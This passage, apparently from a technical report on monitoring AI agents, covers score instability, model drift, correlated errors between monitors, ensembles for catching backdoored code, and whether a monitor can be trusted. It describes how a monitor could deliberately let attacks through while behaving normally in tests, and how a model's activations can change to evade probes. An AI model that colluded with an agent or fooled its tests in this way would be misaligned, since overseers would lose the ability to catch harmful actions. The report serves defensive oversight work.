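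Such small differences matter most near the threshold. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran the decision model Jev five times on the same answers to chemistry questions. Only 2.9% of its verdicts changed between runs, all in cases with an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. An agent monitor might therefore block a command that scores just above the threshold, then let it through when the agent tries again.

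A provider can also replace the model. The researchers requested "jev-latest", a name that points to the newest version, and their main runs did not record which version answered. A stability check on the same day recorded the version and found the same one throughout. An operator who uses such a name could set a threshold on one model and unknowingly apply it to another. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) recommends requesting a fixed version, recording the settings and running a judge at least five times before publishing its results. An operator can also rescore a fixed set of saved transcripts every day, which would reveal most changes that matter.

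Operators can avoid these problems by running their own copy of the weights, but only if they also control how the model runs. Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, got exactly the same scores from open-weight monitors when requests were grouped in the same way. Ferrao and Kumar sped up Gleipnir in several ways that left every score identical when they sent one request at a time, but low-precision arithmetic and caching changed the scores. An operator therefore needs the same weights, prompt, software, precision and grouping of requests to reproduce an old decision.

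With fixed weights, a false-positive rate measured on the operator's own harmless traffic should also hold until the traffic or the software changes.

If a monitor gives no reason for its score, repeatable scoring can partly make up for this. A reviewer can remove one step from the transcript, score it again and see how far the score falls. At Gleipnir 27B's price on a fully used GPU, doing this for all 20 steps of a typical trajectory would cost about one cent. The method fails if two steps are each enough to raise the alarm, because removing either one changes little.

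### When two models make the same mistakes

A reviewer gains little from asking another model for a second opinion if that model makes the same mistakes as the monitor. A monitor may fail to catch its agent's mistakes for the same reason. For example, if both read "clean up old branches" as including the remote copies, the monitor will approve the deletion.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy would predict:

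κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement. For each question, it multiplies the probabilities the two models give to the same option, adds up the products over all options, and then averages over the questions. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two models with independent errors would reach. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, and every question has n options, then

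c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1)

A κ of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and a κ of 1 is the maximum.

Suppose two monitors answer yes or no with full confidence, and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 82% of cases. If they actually agree on 95%, κ is 0.13/0.18, or 0.72. Both are then wrong on 7.5% of cases, so the second monitor is right on only a quarter of the cases the first gets wrong, compared with 90% of them if their errors were independent.

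Goel and colleagues found that language models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These results weaken the case for relying on better models to check each other, but the models are old, the similarity scores come from multiple-choice questions, and the results are correlations.

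Combining several monitors might help if they make different errors. Jha, Koran and colleagues built twelve monitors from GPT-4.1-mini in May 2026, varying only the prompts and the training. They found that 94.6% of varied groups of five monitors beat a single call to the larger GPT-4.1 at about the same cost.

Jha then tested 24 open-weight monitors from nine model families on short programs, some with hidden backdoors. Mixing families brought no measurable improvement. Better monitors agreed with each other more, mainly because the same backdoors were easy or hard for them to detect, while much of the disagreement among weak monitors was error. When Jha chose groups on one set of attacks and tested them on another, the best single monitor had a partial AUROC of 0.733, and the best groups of three reached 0.723. A group of three chosen only for disagreement scored 0.068, close to the 0.05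 expected from random guessing.

The two results are compatible, because Koran and colleagues compared their groups with one larger model, while Jha compared each group with its best member. Jha's groups also outperformed a basic version of the same monitor. An operator should therefore find the best monitor and prompt before considering whether to add others. A second monitor may help more if it uses different evidence, as the probe did in Anthropic's chatbot.

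### Trusting the monitor

A monitor could also let an attack through on purpose. To do this undetected, it would have to recognise the attack, have the goal of letting it succeed, score it low and still behave normally in tests. A weaker model is less likely to manage all of this, which is the main argument for using one to monitor a stronger agent. A linear probe is too simple to plan this, but Ferrao and Kumar note that a model's activations can change in ways that evade the probes reading them.

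An honest monitor can still perform poorly. Ben-Levi and colleagues assumed that their six weak monitors were on the operator's side, and even the best missed about half of the attacks. Larger monitors are not always more competent either. OLMo-2-32B was the largest monitor in Jha's test and among the worst. Operators can measure competence by testing the monitor on actions they already know to be attacks. These tests are weaker evidence of honesty, because a capable monitor that recognised a test could score its attacks correctly and still let a real one through.
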